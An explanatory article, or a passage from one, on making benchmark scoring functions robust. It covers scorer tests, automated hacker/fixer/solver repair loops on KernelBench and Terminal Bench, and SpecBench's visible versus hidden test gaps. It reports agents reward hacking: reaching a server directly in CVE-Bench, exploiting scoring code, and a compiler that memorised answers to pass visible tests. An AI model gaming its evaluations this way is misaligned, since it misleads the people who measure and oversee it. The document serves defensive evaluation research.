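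When a fault produces scores inside the valid range, people have to look for scores that are implausible for the task. Zhu and colleagues advise inspecting outliers in trial runs, and found a fault this way in CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites. Agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often. The attack was supposed to make a website contact a particular server, but the agents could reach the server directly. After the developers blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

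### Testing the scorer

The people who write a scoring function can test it like any other program, with submissions whose correct scores they know in advance. For the strict parity scorer, and again with eight 1s among the 20 labels, a reasonable set would be:

| Submission | Correct result |
|---|---|
| the correct labels | 100% |
| the correct labels with one changed | 95% |
| every label wrong | 0% |
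| all 0s | 60% |
| all 1s | 40% |
| coin flips, averaged over 1,000 puzzles | between 49% and 51% |
| the correct labels in a column, or transposed into a row | rejected |
| the correct labels in two columns of ten | rejected |
| the correct labels twice over, in a list of 40 or in two rows | rejected |
| nothing, an empty list, or a column with no rows | rejected |
| a single 0 | rejected |
| the correct labels with the last one missing | rejected |
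| the correct labels as text, or with one replaced by 2 or NaN | rejected |

The original scoring line passes the first six tests, which are the ones most programmers would think of, but fails on the first submission with an unusual shape. Tests of a scorer therefore need to include output that no sensible candidate would return.

Another useful test is to shuffle a perfect set of predictions. A shuffled list matches 52% of these labels on average, so the score should nearly always drop from 100%. When the predictions are a column, shuffling doesn't change the score from either the original line or the `np.mean` version. If the order of the predictions makes no difference, the scorer isn't matching predictions to the right strings.

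A useful way to check the tests is to put the original line back into the function temporarily. At least one test should then fail.

Benchmark developers have begun to require simple versions of this. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write tasks in the style of Terminal Bench, requires a submission that does nothing to fail and the reference solution to pass. The first check would have caught the impossible airline tasks in τ-bench. But the original parity line passes both, since a solver that returns nothing scores 0 and a correct flat list scores 100%.

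A correct solution's score can vary from run to run. In one task, a program learns the meanings of words from text. Bercovich ran it 25 times and checked how well the program completed a standard analogy. The expected word was always among the top 75 answers, but its rank varied between 1 and 40. Any cut-off stricter than 40 would have failed some honest runs. The only way to discover this range is to run the reference solution repeatedly before setting the threshold.

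Running agents on a task reveals problems that nobody planned for. Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* recommends studying failed runs to see whether the task is hard or the instructions and tests are at fault. Bercovich suggests running attempts in batches of five and looking for patterns in the failures. He also recommends a trial in which the agent is told to cheat, so that the developers learn which tasks are vulnerable before anyone else does.

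### Automated attack and repair

Zhong and colleagues automated this last idea. They began with the audit in which leading models passed 323 of 1,968 tasks without solving them. The models had seen only the task descriptions, not the scoring code. A language model classified 3,632 (75%) of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. The team checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no attempts wrongly classified as hacks.

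Their repair procedure uses three roles, which language models can fill:

1. A *hacker* tries to earn full marks without solving the task. It has up to three attempts.
2. If the hacker succeeds, a *fixer* edits the scoring function to block what it did.
3. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edit stays. Otherwise the procedure reverses the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

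The cycle repeats until the hacker can't find another exploit or the budget runs out. To make a fairly weak hacker more useful, the team let it read the scoring code. They also pooled fixes, so that one made for a single task could protect others with the same scoring software.

KernelBench was one of their two test cases. Its scoring function already checked the shape of the output, but 62% of attacks based on publicly known exploits still succeeded. Most of the fixes therefore changed the code around the comparison. The final version runs the reference and the candidate in separate processes, protects the timer, and uses random seeds that the candidate can't predict. It also rejects array types that delay their calculations, much as the parity scorer accepts only plain numbers.

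After these repairs, none of the known exploits worked. Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints fell from 76% to 0%, although the weaker Gemini 3 Flash had done all the hacking and fixing. The team ran these tests on a single task because all the tasks in that part of KernelBench share a scoring function.

However, the repaired scorer rejected every honest solution. To save time, the team had used a fixed reference solution as the solver on KernelBench. The reference never used PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code, so nothing alerted the fixer when it blocked that method for everyone. The team then showed the fixer some of the rejected honest solutions and had it relax the rules. The acceptance rate for Gemini's honest solutions returned to 98%, its level before the repairs, and the known attacks still failed.

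On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a language model was the solver throughout. Known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The pass rate for honest solutions also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. For a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer had added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference, which rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method. The paper concludes that solver performance was preserved, which is true of KernelBench after the relaxation but not of Terminal Bench.

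An overlapping team improved on these results four months later in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Their system first moves the scoring function into a separate sandbox from the agent and copies across only the output files on a list. It drafts this list, which is an output contract for files, by running the reference solution and recording what changes. The fixer can later shorten or extend the list. When the fixer couldn't revise it, attackers who could read the scoring code succeeded 86.6% of the time instead of 63.1%.

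Each repair now has to pass three checks. A reviewer looks for weakened tests, the system replays known honest solutions, and a solver with no knowledge of the scoring code attempts the task from scratch. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but left the list without a file that a new solution needed. The solver's attempt exposed the problem, and the fixer put the file back.

The main results from both studies are:

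| Study and benchmark | Attacking model | Known exploits | Attacks without hints | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98%, after relaxation |
| Zhong and colleagues, Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% | 76.1% → 65.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues, KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 67.9% → 0% | 93.1% → 0% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
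| Zeng and colleagues, Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 95.4% → 5.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |

The rows use different tasks and attackers, so the October figures don't prove by themselves that the newer method is better. The experiments within the October study are stronger evidence. Moving the scorer to its own sandbox cut unhinted attacks on Terminal Bench from 69.9% to 30.1%, and repairs then reduced them to 12.1%. Without the three checks, 71.2% of honest solutions were accepted instead of 91.2%, so most rejections of honest work in such a procedure seem avoidable.

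Attackers who can read the scoring code remain a problem. With that access, Opus 5 succeeded in 99.3% of its attacks on the original Terminal Bench tasks and in 63.1% after all the repairs. On KernelBench the rate fell only from 98.1% to 81.1%. This matters for systems like the Self-Taught Optimizer, which deliberately show the scoring code to the model.

The extent of the original problem is also uncertain. Zeng and colleagues count 409 vulnerable environments out of 1,860 (22%) in 3,632 trajectories, while the earlier paper reports 323 out of 1,968 (16%) from the same trajectories.

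Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the scorer. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The tests run inside the container, where the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no scoring function that runs there can tell the two apart.

### Well-formed output that fails the specification

These techniques help a scoring function measure what its tests cover, but they can't make the tests cover everything the designers want. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure this shortfall as the difference between a program's pass rate on visible tests of single features and its pass rate on hidden tests that combine those features.

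The 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000, with 1,779 visible and 2,783 hidden tests in total. Each task has a reference program that passes all its tests, so a gap between visible and hidden test results can't come from contradictory requirements.

For tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. In the fitted trend, though, size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

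The compiler that looked up memorised answers passed 97% of its visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. Its output had the right form on every visible test, so no output contract would have rejected it. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Because the search used the visible score, it chose the compiler with memorised answers over the real one.

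Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Combined features are harder to get right than single ones, so a program with ordinary bugs would also do worse on the hidden tests, even if nobody had selected it for its visible score. A program that fails every test has a gap of 0, so a small gap doesn't show that a program works. The hidden pass rate is therefore the more important number, and the gap mainly shows how much the visible pass rate overstates it.

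Showing agents more of the tests had mixed results. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9. It rose by 25 points for the compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that nobody had tuned to the benchmark. It had passed all of the more than 900 programs in the established test collection its developers used. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The established collection did not reveal this because it checks only that valid programs run correctly.
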